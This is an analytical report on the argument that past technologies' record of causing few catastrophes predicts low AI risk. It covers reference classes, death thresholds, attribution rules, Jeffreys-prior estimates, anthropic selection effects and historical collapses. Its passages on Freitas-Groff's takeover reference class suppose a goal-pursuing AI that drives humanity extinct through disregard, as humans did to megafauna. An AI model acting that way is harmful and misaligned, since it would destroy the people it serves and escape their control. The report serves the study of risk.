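# Catastrophe thresholds and the count of disasters caused by past technologies

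## The argument from past technologies and the thresholds it depends on

The argument from past technologies is a way of estimating how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. People who make it point out that earlier technologies, from farming to the Internet, also upended the societies that adopted them, but none led to a disaster on the scale that some AI researchers now warn about. They conclude that AI probably will not either. Part of the argument's appeal is that it requires only a list of technologies and a count of disasters, with no view about how AI works.

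The number of catastrophes caused by past technologies depends on the catastrophe threshold, the minimum harm an event must do to count as a catastrophe. If the threshold is human extinction, the number is zero. If it is ten million deaths, twentieth-century wars and pandemics become candidates, and counting them requires judging which technologies caused them.

### The steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

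1. List the major technologies of the past.
2. Count those that caused a catastrophe.
3. Divide the count by the length of the list.
4. Use the resulting share as the starting estimate for AI, and move away from it only for specific reasons to think that AI is different.

Forecasters call the list in step 1 a reference class, which is the set of past cases they compare a new case to. The share in step 3 is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. A base rate can be per technology or per year, and the choice matters here because some technologies have had much more time to do harm than others. A rate per technology gives bronze, which has been around for nearly 5,000 years, the same weight as the Internet, which has been around for a few decades.

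Most versions of the argument take their reference class from economics. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it is used across most of an economy, as the steam engine and electricity came to be. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar catalogued such technologies in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. They define a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, has many uses, and creates many spillovers, or openings for new inventions elsewhere. For example, the computer made precisely controlled robots possible, which then changed how factories work.

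The argument works only if AI belongs in this class. *AI and the Economy* (2026) puts it there on three tests: application across industries, continuous improvement, and strong complementarity with other innovations. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about large language models (the systems that generate text in chatbots), applied the stricter 2005 criteria and found the case hard to make, because such models were not a single recognisable technology and few fields yet used them widely. The point about use reflected conditions in 2023, and *AI and the Economy* now describes applications in nearly every sector.

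The point about singleness depends on a definition that the economists later loosened. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, allow "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies", and treat electricity as a bundle that includes dynamos, alternators, transformers and transmission lines. They add that a technology becomes a general purpose technology over time. The computer clearly made that transition between 1950 and 1990, though the exact date is debatable. By that standard, AI looks like a reasonable example, or at least a likely one.

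General-purpose technologies may still be the wrong reference class for AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) separate the claim that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology from the much larger claim that it will change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. In their view, electricity and the internal combustion engine did not alone change the nature of civilization as the agricultural revolution did. Someone who expects AI to have effects of that size should compare it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That class has only two members, so the share of them that caused a catastrophe is a very weak guide to the risk from AI.

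### The 24 technologies

Every count that follows uses Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of 24 technologies. The dates are rough and mark when each technology came into common use in the West, often long after its invention.

| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants (9000–8000 BC), domestication of animals (8500–7500 BC), smelting of ore (8000–7000 BC), the wheel (4000–3000 BC), writing (3400–3200 BC), bronze (2800 BC), iron (1200 BC) | 7 |
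| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 3 |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production (manufacturing with minimal stocks and waste), the Internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

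The dates come from Lipsey (2007), *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory*, a keynote address in which he reprinted the list. His version has 25 items, the last two both numbered 24. The extra item is the heavy plough, which Lipsey included because it transformed agriculture, then perhaps 95 percent of the economy, though he noted that it lacks the multiple uses of the others. Without the plough there are 24 items, the total *Position* gives for the 2005 criteria.

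The count of 24 could reasonably be lower or higher. Lipsey and his colleagues later merged the computer and the Internet into one technology, which makes 23. He also acknowledges that nanotechnology had not yet had much effect and was listed for its promise. Since it had little chance to cause a catastrophe, there is a case for dropping it too, which leaves 22. However, Bekar and colleagues now prefer a definition that requires wide use across the economy but no longer requires many uses, so that it includes the railway and the three-masted ship, which have one generic use each. Under that definition, the heavy plough could arguably be restored to the list.

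Changing the length of the list has little effect on the base rate. If exactly one technology caused a catastrophe, the share is 4 percent with 25 entries and 4.5 percent with 22. Changing the number of technologies counted as causing a catastrophe has a much larger effect. If a lower threshold raises that number from one to five, the share on the standard list rises from about 4 percent to about 21 percent.

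A more radical revision of the list would matter, though, and economic historians have proposed revisions in both directions. Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships qualify when screws, which go into almost any mechanical device, do not. He asked the same about ball-bearings, pulleys and levers, and doubted whether the factory system is a technique at all. Adding many small, harmless devices would lower the base rate. Bekar and colleagues report that other scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: steam, electrification and, with more dispute, information technology. One catastrophe on a list of three gives a base rate of 33 percent.

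Bekar and colleagues reply that these technologies differ from others in degree, and that any such class has uncertain cases at its edge. That is a fair defence of the concept for studying economic growth, its original purpose, but it helps less with counting disasters. They chose technologies for how widely an economy uses them and how many further inventions they make possible, and those criteria leave out some obvious candidates for causing mass death. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons are not among the 24. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe nuclear weapons as transformative for warfare and international relations, but economists do not generally class them as general-purpose. (Some do count nuclear energy, which was among the economist Vernon Ruttan's six.) A low count on this list is therefore partly a result of how the economists drew it up. The list does have the advantage that its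 compilers had no stake in the debate about AI.

### Four thresholds and no standard

Four thresholds span most of the range in published work on global risk:

- **Human extinction:** no people remain, or the few who do cannot sustain themselves or reproduce.
- **Global collapse:** states, large-scale trade and industrial or comparable production disappear worldwide, but people survive.
- **The death of a tenth of humanity:** about 800 million people at today's population.
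- **Ten million deaths:** roughly one in every 800 people now alive.

A threshold of a tenth of humanity is now eighty times higher than a threshold of ten million people. Unlike the fixed number, it grows with the population, so it was far lower in the Bronze Age than it is today.

No authority has settled on any of the four. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a bibliographic database, found 3,437 documents that mention either "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and report varying definitions of both terms. Global catastrophic risk commonly means the risk that a "significant fraction" of humanity dies, or that people's well-being drops sharply across the world. The definition gives no number for either. Existential risk usually covers extinction and outcomes that scholars judge to be about as bad, such as a permanent global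 collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. The dictatorship is a case of disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, and a threshold based on deaths would not capture it because it need not kill anyone.

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, likewise writes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition", and notes that definitions typically differ in the severity they require. Numerical thresholds vary widely. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume that brought the term to prominence, set the threshold somewhere between 10,000 and ten million deaths, though ÓhÉigeartaigh cites them for the ten-million figure alone. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose a tenth of humanity in 2016, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the same fraction. Atkinson had chosen a quarter in 1999. Maher and Baum (2013)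 asked whether an event exceeds the resilience of global civilization and so causes its collapse, and set no death toll. Some early work on nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling of the climate by smoke from burning cities, was about extinction.

Thresholds for a catastrophe can range from 10,000 deaths to the death of everyone alive, a factor of about 800,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives estimates of the 1918 influenza pandemic's death toll that range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. Under any of these estimates, the pandemic is a global catastrophe if the threshold is ten million deaths, but not if it is a tenth of humanity. People who agree on the facts about 1918 can therefore count different numbers of catastrophes because they use different thresholds.

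### The time window and the kind of attribution

Even with the threshold fixed, two further choices change the count.

A catastrophe threshold depends partly on its time window, the period within which deaths must occur to count as one event. A threshold of ten million deaths with no time window does not distinguish ten million deaths in a year from ten million over a century, though the two would be very different to live through.

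The other choice is how to assign responsibility. Under direct attribution, a technology counts only if its own use or failure caused the deaths, as when an airplane drops bombs or a dam bursts. Under contributing attribution, a technology also counts if something else caused the deaths but the harm could not have grown so large without the technology.

An invented example shows how much these choices affect the count. A world has ten general-purpose technologies, and the catastrophe threshold is one million deaths. Eight of the ten have killed hardly anyone. Smoke from home stoves kills 40,000 people a year for fifty years, two million in all. River barges carry a fever out of a remote valley where every earlier outbreak had died out, and it kills three million people in four years. The table gives the number of technologies that caused a catastrophe.

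| Time window | Direct attribution | Contributing attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 (barges) |
| Fifty years | 1 of 10 (stoves) | 2 of 10 (stoves and barges) |

A five-year window excludes the stoves, because their smoke killed only 200,000 people in any five-year period. Counting only directly caused deaths excludes the barges, because the fever killed the victims. Depending on these choices, the base rate ranges from zero to 20 percent, even though everyone in this example agrees on the deaths.

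Real cases are harder to classify than the barges, and contributing attribution can become too broad. According to Lipsey, armies with interlocking bronze shields and bronze spears could surround a smaller force and wipe it out with few losses of their own. This made large armies worth having, which allowed multi-city empires and began the era of more or less continuous organised warfare "in which we still live". Taken literally, this account makes bronze a contributor to every war since the third millennium BC, including the two world wars. Under the narrower definition above, a technology contributes only if the particular harm could not have grown so large without it. The world wars could have grown as large without bronze shields, so bronze does not count as a contributor to them.

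The problem partly remains because of how economists define general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues list six required characteristics, one of which is that the technology has no close substitutes, meaning that many of its applications would not work without it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly say that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely lead to catastrophic loss of life. A technology on which so much of an economy depends will tend to be indispensable to that economy's wars and to the spread of its epidemics. Contributing attribution will therefore give high counts for this list almost by definition.

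Direct attribution errs the other way, by leaving out the ship that carries an epidemic to a new continent and the railway that carries an army to the front. Most historians would find that an odd way to explain either disaster. Some writers on global risk already lean towards the wider view. ÓhÉigeartaigh, for example, groups natural pandemics with the threats that human activity causes or is closely linked to, because their spread depends so much on how people interact with one another and with their environment.

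There is no neutral way to choose between direct and contributing attribution, so from here on this report gives every count under both, with its time window. The direct count is the lower figure and the contributing count is the upper one.

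## Human extinction: no technology has caused it

At the threshold of human extinction, the direct count and the contributing count are both zero of 24 technologies for any time window, because humans have not gone extinct. The list omits gunpowder and nuclear weapons, but adding them would leave both counts at zero.

The threshold allows for a few survivors, as long as they cannot sustain themselves or reproduce. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that a catastrophe would have to reach people across the wide range of environments they live in, and that humanity would have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. Forecasters sometimes use a small fixed number of survivors instead, because they need questions with definite answers. No technology has caused human extinction under either definition. The best-known candidate for a near miss is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago,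 but newer evidence makes it unlikely that humanity came close to extinction then. Toba also erupted tens of thousands of years before the first technology on the list.

### What a count of zero can show

A count of zero does not mean that the risk was zero. Suppose that every major technology independently has the same chance, p, of causing extinction. The chance that none of 24 technologies causes extinction is then (1 − p)^24.

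| Chance that each technology causes extinction | Chance that none of the 24 does |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 17 million |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 1% | 79% |

Humanity's survival of all 24 technologies is very hard to reconcile with an extinction risk of 20 percent per technology, and at 10 percent it would have required some luck. The record is a poor guide to risks below about 5 percent, since humanity would usually survive all 24 technologies whether the risk from each was 1 percent or 2 percent. That difference still matters a great deal, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

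Nuclear weapons are a good example of a serious risk that has not caused human extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, as they assume for illustration, the risk that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the yearly risk from natural causes. Yet humanity would survive such a year at least 1,999 times in 2,000, and the number of extinctions caused by technology would still be zero.

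### The Jeffreys estimate

Dividing zero by 24 gives a base rate of zero, which is clearly too confident. The usual remedy is to combine the record with a prior, a judgement about the likely values of p before seeing any cases. A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. He wanted a rule that gives consistent answers however one expresses the unknown quantity, for example as a probability or as odds. The estimate follows in four steps:

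1. For an outcome that either happens or does not, Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2).
2. If k of n technologies caused a catastrophe, the probability of that record is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).
3. Multiplying the two gives the updated distribution, which is proportional to p^(k − 1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − k − 1/2).
4. This is a beta distribution, a standard family for unknown probabilities, with parameters k + 1/2 and n − k + 1/2. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

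None of the 24 technologies on the list has caused human extinction (k = 0, n = 24), so the estimate is 0.5/25, or 2 percent. This is the same as adding one imaginary technology to the list and counting it as half a catastrophe.

The numerator consists entirely of that imaginary half. The real technologies affect the estimate only through their number, and the choice of prior matters about as much. A prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives 1/26, or 3.8 percent. The 2 percent estimate is the mean of a skewed distribution whose median is about 0.9 percent.

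Small changes to the list of technologies barely affect the estimate, as with the raw base rate. It is 2.2 percent with 22 technologies and 1.9 percent with 25. Much shorter lists raise it a lot. It is 12.5 percent for the three general-purpose technologies that some economic historians recognise since the industrial revolution. If AI belongs with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the list has two members and the estimate is 17 percent. None of these cases involved human extinction, and the estimates from short lists are high only because two or three cases barely move the prior.

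### Inventions that might have looked dangerous

The 24 technologies include the wheel and writing, which probably gave nobody reason to fear human extinction. Someone worried about AI could fairly object that harmless inventions are poor evidence about the dangers of AI.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used a reference class that goes some way to meet this objection. He wanted a starting estimate of the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of thinking. One of his reference classes consists of past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. He drew them from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and counted them in three ways:

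- By category: he picked out every invention for which he could construct a story about how it risked something like extinction, and grouped them so that an invention and its replacements counted once.
- By invention: he counted individual inventions without grouping them.
- By share: he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to work out how many past technologies he would have found threatening.

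He then applied the Jeffreys formula with no extinctions, which he writes as 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of inventions. We can therefore work out from his estimates roughly how many inventions each count contained.

| Way of counting | Implied number of inventions | Estimate, first 10 years | Estimate, first 50 years | 99th-percentile limit, first 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 10 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 36.9% |
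| By invention | 91 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| By share | 7.5 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 46.1% |

The fifty-year estimates are higher because they are based on fewer inventions, about 9, 81 and 7. Presumably he left out inventions too recent to have a fifty-year record.

The last column gives the risk per invention at which a record with no extinctions would have had only a 1 percent chance of occurring. He calculates it as 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which gives 17.5 percent for the list of 24 technologies. Despite the name, it is not a percentile of the Jeffreys distribution and does not depend on the prior. These limits help show which views the record rules out, but they are not estimates of the risk.

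Much of the spread comes from what counts as one invention. Counting by invention treats each improved version of a weapon as a new test that humanity passed. An improved version is usually about as dangerous as its predecessor, so surviving it adds little information. AI as a whole also looks more like a category than a single invention. Both points favour 4.5 percent over 0.5 percent. But the choice of threatening inventions is subjective, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, and it must be hard to judge how alarming an invention once looked now that we know humanity survived it.

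He suggests treating these estimates as something like an upper bound and expects them to be too high, because the Jeffreys prior has a mean of 50 percent before any data and the formula leaves out other evidence about extinction, such as how long the species has lasted. His other reference classes give some support for this. For threats with some empirical basis for estimating risk, such as asteroids and biological attacks, his weighted average is about 0.005 percent over fifty years. The equivalent average for past inventions is 3.9 percent, more than 700 times higher.

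That is a good reason to think the formula overstates the risk from a typical invention, but a weaker one in the case of AI. Our species' long survival is evidence about hazards that were present throughout, and AI was not among them. Freitas-Groff also argues that killing everyone by accident is difficult, and that a system pursuing goals is more likely to do it. His upper bound is therefore best read as a limit on how much alarm the history of inventions can justify before considering how AI differs.

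### Nobody could have recorded an extinction

If any technology had caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to count it. Any count will therefore be zero, whether technologies are very safe or humanity has been very lucky. Other disasters do not have this problem because they leave survivors who can record them.

This problem is called an observation selection effect. The cases people can observe are a biased sample because some outcomes leave no observers. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated how large this bias could be, mainly for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the worlds that still contain people, the share that went through the catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 percent and Q is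 10 percent, that share is 1 in 11. Survivors who took that share for the true probability of a catastrophe would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly end humanity. Q is zero for extinction by definition, so on this view the 24 clean records provide no evidence about the risk of extinction.

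Even if it is right to ignore the fact that no technology has caused human extinction, it does not follow that technology is dangerous. Ignoring the record leaves everyone with the estimate they had before looking at it. That estimate is 50 percent for someone using the Jeffreys prior, a figure very few people would defend, and close to zero for someone who already thought extinction from technology nearly impossible.

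Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record does count as evidence. He holds that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even though they could not easily have had different evidence. He compares the clean record to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make anyone confident that the chance of heads is close to zero.

One might reply that whoever flips the coin could have seen heads, whereas nobody could have seen an extinction. To answer this, he imagines Jill, a Martian whose species faces no extinction risk and who studies Earth's history. She could have discovered that a supervolcano had wiped out life on Earth. Instead, she finds that people have survived for a great many generations, and she reasonably infers that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about its history.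 The only relevant difference between them is who they are, and this gives him no reason to think that fatal eruptions are more common than she does.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5. Survivors in a world with frequent, deadly catastrophes would find few of them in their past, but humanity rarely survives long in such a world. With P at 50 percent and Q at 10 percent, humanity has a 55 percent chance of getting through each period, and about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of getting through 24. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that P is low, and he shows that this cancels out the underestimate. He expects resistance to his assumption that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers who study how to reason about one's place among all observers would reject it. Still, his conclusion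 seems more plausible, because the alternative requires Jack and Jill to disagree while sharing all the relevant facts.

For readers unsure which side is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how much the effect could distort estimates of natural risks. They assumed that early humans needed some time to become observers, meaning able to collect and analyse data on their own survival. If that could have happened early by chance, the distortion is small. In their simplest model, it less than doubles the highest extinction rates compatible with the record. The distortion becomes severe only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear. They find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made the transition to modern human behaviour more than 100,000 years before most of humanity.

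Even in the model with a fixed waiting time, survival is uninformative only until observers appear, and every later year counts fully as evidence. The problem therefore applies less to recent technologies. People who could keep and analyse records existed long before the airplane or the computer, so there would have been observers whether or not humanity survived those inventions. Freitas-Groff likewise considers nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and nanotechnology recent enough to avoid heavy selection.

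Ten of the 24 technologies on the list date from before the late 18th century and could be excluded because people had to survive them for modern science to develop. None of the other 14 has caused human extinction, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 3.3 percent. Counting only the eight from the 20th and 21st centuries gives 5.6 percent. Both estimates are higher than the 2 percent for all 24, but far below 50 percent.

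There are two reservations about relying on recent technologies. First, someone could insist on conditioning on the existence of people alive today, which does require that humans did not go extinct last century. This is the position of Ćirković and colleagues, and the argument about Jack and Jill applies equally to it. Second, recent technologies have had much less time to cause an extinction.

### Extinctions of other species

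Humans have caused the extinction of many other species. According to figures that Freitas-Groff cites, half the species and 67 percent of the genera of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after people arrived, between about 38,000 and 2,000 BC. These losses do not belong in the count of 24, because the victims were other animals and the cause was the arrival of a species rather than the adoption of a technology. They form a different reference class, for estimating how many less capable species survive when a newly capable one appears among them.

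Anyone who thinks of AI as a new kind of agent, rather than a tool that people use, has reason to prefer this class. Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight of all, and gives past inventions far less, although he says that AGI fits most obviously among inventions. Choosing it changes the estimate enormously, and also makes it much less certain:

| Reference class | Estimated chance of extinction |
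|---|---|
| 24 general-purpose technologies, none of which caused extinction | 2% |
| Humans alone (share of megafauna species lost) | 50% |
| Average over the 8 living species of great ape | 6.25% |
| Average over about 450 species of primate | 0.11% |

He gets the averages by dividing the human figure by the number of species, because he knows of no other ape or primate that has driven another species extinct. Whether that division makes sense depends on which human trait caused the extinctions. If it was general intelligence, the other primates are relevant. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. If it was something only humans have, such as language or cumulative culture, averaging over other primates understates the danger.

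The time scale is also hard to translate, because people took thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna and an AI might act much faster. When Freitas-Groff measures time in calendar years, he takes the expected effect of an AI in its first ten years as roughly zero. When he measures it in computation, he estimates a chance of about 25 percent that an AI would, within ten years, match all the thinking humanity had done up to the megafauna extinctions. This lowers the 50 percent in the table to about 12 percent.

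One objection is that humans killed off other animals through hunting, disease and competition for habitat, and an AI might do none of these. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways a species expands into an ecosystem without regard for other species, and that an AI could use resources with the same disregard. Humans may be better placed than those animals were, because people get to design AI.

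The class does include other human species, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that *Homo sapiens* probably drove some of them to extinction. If "human" covers the whole genus *Homo*, human extinctions have already happened, probably caused by a more capable relative. Even so, the 50 percent figure for humans alone comes from a single species. Anyone who thinks the two revolutions are too few cases to estimate the risk from AI should be at least as cautious about an estimate based on one.

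## Collapse of civilization: regional cases, none worldwide

Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but there is no agreed point at which a damaged civilization counts as collapsed. Current definitions differ so much that the same event can count as a collapse under one but not another. No collapse has been worldwide under any reasonably strict definition. Several have been regional, and a technology on the list of 24 probably contributed to at least two of them.

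### Definitions of collapse

The lowest threshold comes from American law. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (U.S. Code, 2022). It reserved the term "existential risk" for human extinction. The definition of global catastrophic risk sets no minimum death toll, duration or size of setback, so on a loose reading the Second World War would qualify. Congress listed examples including severe pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, and required the Department of Homeland Security to report on such risks within a year and every ten years after that.

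The research organisation RAND wrote the first assessment under the Act, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It takes the phrase about setting back civilization to mean collapse, which it defines as a relatively rapid breakdown of social and political order that causes a significant loss of stability, generally with large-scale death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. This definition is stricter than the statute's wording, since a world war that left most governments standing would not meet it. Elsewhere, the report also counts slow harms, such as a collapse that builds up gradually as critical infrastructure comes to depend on AI.

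The assessment also explains why a death toll alone is a poor test. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so each reaches a threshold of ten million deaths every year, yet civilization has persisted. The assessment infers that people who use such a threshold must have in mind new events that might bring civilization down. But it does not use the same threshold throughout. Its climate chapter, which Pielke quotes at length in *Global Existential Risks*, notes that there is no accepted threshold for a global catastrophe in health, then cites another report's figure of a quarter of the population, or about two billion people.

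According to Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, asked whether an event could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory. Its examples ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilization and extinction. An event could meet this test without killing anyone, but a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would not meet it if the world later returned to its earlier trajectory.

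The philosopher William MacAskill defines collapse as society losing the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. Of these definitions, his is the hardest to meet in the modern world, and it doesn't apply to the ancient world, because nobody in 1200 BC had industrial capacity to lose. The three hypothetical events below show how the definitions apply.

| Event | Statute of 2022 | RAND's definition | Changed trajectory | Lost industrial capacity |
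|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world war ruins many countries, which rebuild within 20 years | Yes | No | No | No |
| Living standards stop improving for good, with no mass death | Arguably | No | Yes | No |
| States and factories disappear worldwide and return after 300 years | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The "unclear" answer depends on whether the rebuilt civilization has prospects as good as the old one's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates this question from how long a collapse lasts, because societies can lose essential capacities for centuries and still recover them. It proposes no numerical threshold. Anyone assessing a collapse would have to state which functions of society matter, measure how much of each was lost, and decide what would count as restoring them.

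The counts below use the threshold for global collapse set out at the start. It covers the loss of "industrial or comparable" production, so it can also apply to pre-industrial societies. A regional collapse is a similar loss in one part of the world.

### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC

In the 13th century BC, Egypt, Assyria, Babylon and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey traded, fought and exchanged diplomats with one another. Small palace states ruled Greece. The historian Bret Devereaux (2026) describes in *Collections* how this system collapsed between about 1220 and 1170 BC. Nearly all the Greek palace centres fell, the Hittite Empire disappeared, and fire destroyed Ugarit, a major port on the Syrian coast, after its king wrote to the Hittites begging for reinforcements.

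The damage was uneven. Athens, Byblos and Sidon remained settled and important throughout. Assyria shrank to its homeland but later became a larger power than before, while Egypt kept its central government for about another century. Devereaux's impression is that scholars have moved somewhat away from the idea of a general collapse, because archaeologists keep finding sites that escaped destruction or declined at a different time.

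Greece lost the most. Many people left the towns, and large-scale stone building stopped for centuries. The Greeks' only script, Linear B, vanished with the palaces that used it, and they could not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet in the 8th century BC, some 400 years later. The loss looks smaller in a regional average. Morris (2017), in *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse*, finds that the collapse cut the Western score on an index of social development by 8 percent between 1300 and 1000 BC. He puts the index's margin of error at up to 10 percent, so the figure is only a rough indication.

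Most specialists now blame a combination of causes, including drought, expensive wars, internal unrest, raids and the loss of trade. The latest evidence on drought comes from Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang, who used a climate model to reconstruct the past 8,000 years in the region. They found that the worst droughts came when several natural cycles coincided, on top of a slow drying caused by changes in the Earth's orbit (Stockholm University, *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations*, 2026). This helps explain the drought's severity, but the model's results don't establish that drought brought down the palaces. Devereaux adds the geographical clue that Greece, Anatolia and the Levant, which relied on rain for their crops, suffered more than Egypt and Mesopotamia, which relied on irrigation.

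However, palace records from Pylos in Greece suggest that women and children were receiving on average 128 percent of the calories they needed just before the collapse. The figure comes from a 1993 book by the historian Robert Drews, who blamed a change in warfare instead. In his account, the great kingdoms relied on archers in chariots, and raiders discovered that large numbers of men on foot could beat the chariots with javelins and long slashing swords.

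Drews argues that weapons caused the Bronze Age collapse. The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (*The end of the Bronze Age*, 1994) was not persuaded, pointing out that a Libyan force using the new tactics lost to Egypt in 1208 BC, with some 10,000 dead. No text clearly states that the raiders who burned Ugarit overpowered chariots, and Drews himself admitted to some guessing.

An older theory held that the switch from bronze to iron weapons caused the collapse. Drews rejected it, arguing that 96 percent of the region's 12th-century weapons were bronze and only 3 percent iron, and that iron did not overtake bronze until the 10th century. The reviewer warned that Drews gave percentages without the underlying numbers, and that the percentages could reflect which weapons happened to survive. Still, the gap is so large that iron can hardly have been the cause.

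Bronze has a better claim to having caused a regional collapse, though not mainly as a weapon. Making it requires copper and tin, which almost never occur in the same place, so every large army depended on long-distance trade. When the Hittite Empire fell, Egypt, Assyria and Babylon lost a trading partner and at least some of their access to tin. The archaeologist Eric Cline told Roos, a writer for History.com, that a domino effect followed once the trade routes broke. According to a podcast summary on Audioboom (2025), Cline has also drawn on computer modelling in which the fall of the Hittites and Ugarit together was enough to bring down the whole network.

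This makes bronze a contributing cause of the collapse, since dependence on it helped trouble spread between states. The case is uncertain, because rulers also needed imported luxuries to keep their aristocracies loyal, so a fragile trading network might have existed without bronze, and the drought would have come anyway. I think it is more likely than not that the collapse would have been smaller if each kingdom could have made its weapons from local materials.

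### The western Roman Empire

Roman government in the west broke up over the 5th century AD, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. The eastern half of the empire lasted almost another thousand years. The city of Rome, which once held about a million people, did not reach that size again until the 1930s. Devereaux considers the Bronze Age collapse meaningfully more severe. Latin, the Church and much Roman law survived in the kingdoms that replaced the empire in the west. The worst losses came at the edges, as they had in the Bronze Age, and Devereaux compares Britain's isolation after the Romans left with Greece's after the Bronze Age collapse.

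Historians usually explain the fall of the Western Roman Empire by civil wars, invasions and lost tax revenue, with disease and climate as possible further causes. Few blame a technology. Both halves of the empire had used lead pipes for centuries before the decline, and the eastern half survived, which is evidence against the popular theory that lead poisoning from the pipes caused the fall.

Morris argues that the Antonine Plague of the 2nd century AD led to a long economic and social decline, and that horses on the steppes did more than ships to bring the diseases of East and West together. If so, domesticated animals indirectly helped to weaken Rome. But the plague struck three centuries before the last western emperor fell, and too much happened in between to conclude that horses were necessary for a collapse that large.

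### The states of the Americas after 1492

Spanish soldiers and their Indigenous allies took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Other Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, and the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572. The conquerors destroyed governments and temples, priests burned most of the Maya books, and epidemics killed a large share of the population. People eventually forgot how to read the Maya script, and scholars deciphered most of it only in the 20th century.

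None of these states ever returned, so this collapse was the most lasting of the three. It also fits the definition least well, because Spain built new governments over the same territory, and long-distance trade and mining grew under its rule. Greece after 1200 BC had nothing comparable, because no outside power took over the ruined palaces. The American case counts as a collapse if the definition requires only that the existing states fell, but probably not if it requires that the region was left without states.

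The role of technology is clearer here than in the other two cases. The Spaniards and their diseases could not have crossed the Atlantic in such numbers without ocean-going ships, and the three-masted sailing ship is on the list of 24. Spanish steel and horses also helped, but most of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan were Indigenous allies, many with weapons edged with volcanic glass. Smallpox had also struck the city the year before it fell. For these reasons, many historians give disease and local alliances more weight than Spanish arms.

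### The regional and global counts

| Regional collapse | Time it took | Direct attribution | Contributing attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | About 50 years | None, or bronze if Drews is right | Bronze |
| Western Roman Empire | About 100 years | None | None |
| American states | About 50 years | None, or iron if Spanish arms were decisive | Three-masted sailing ship |

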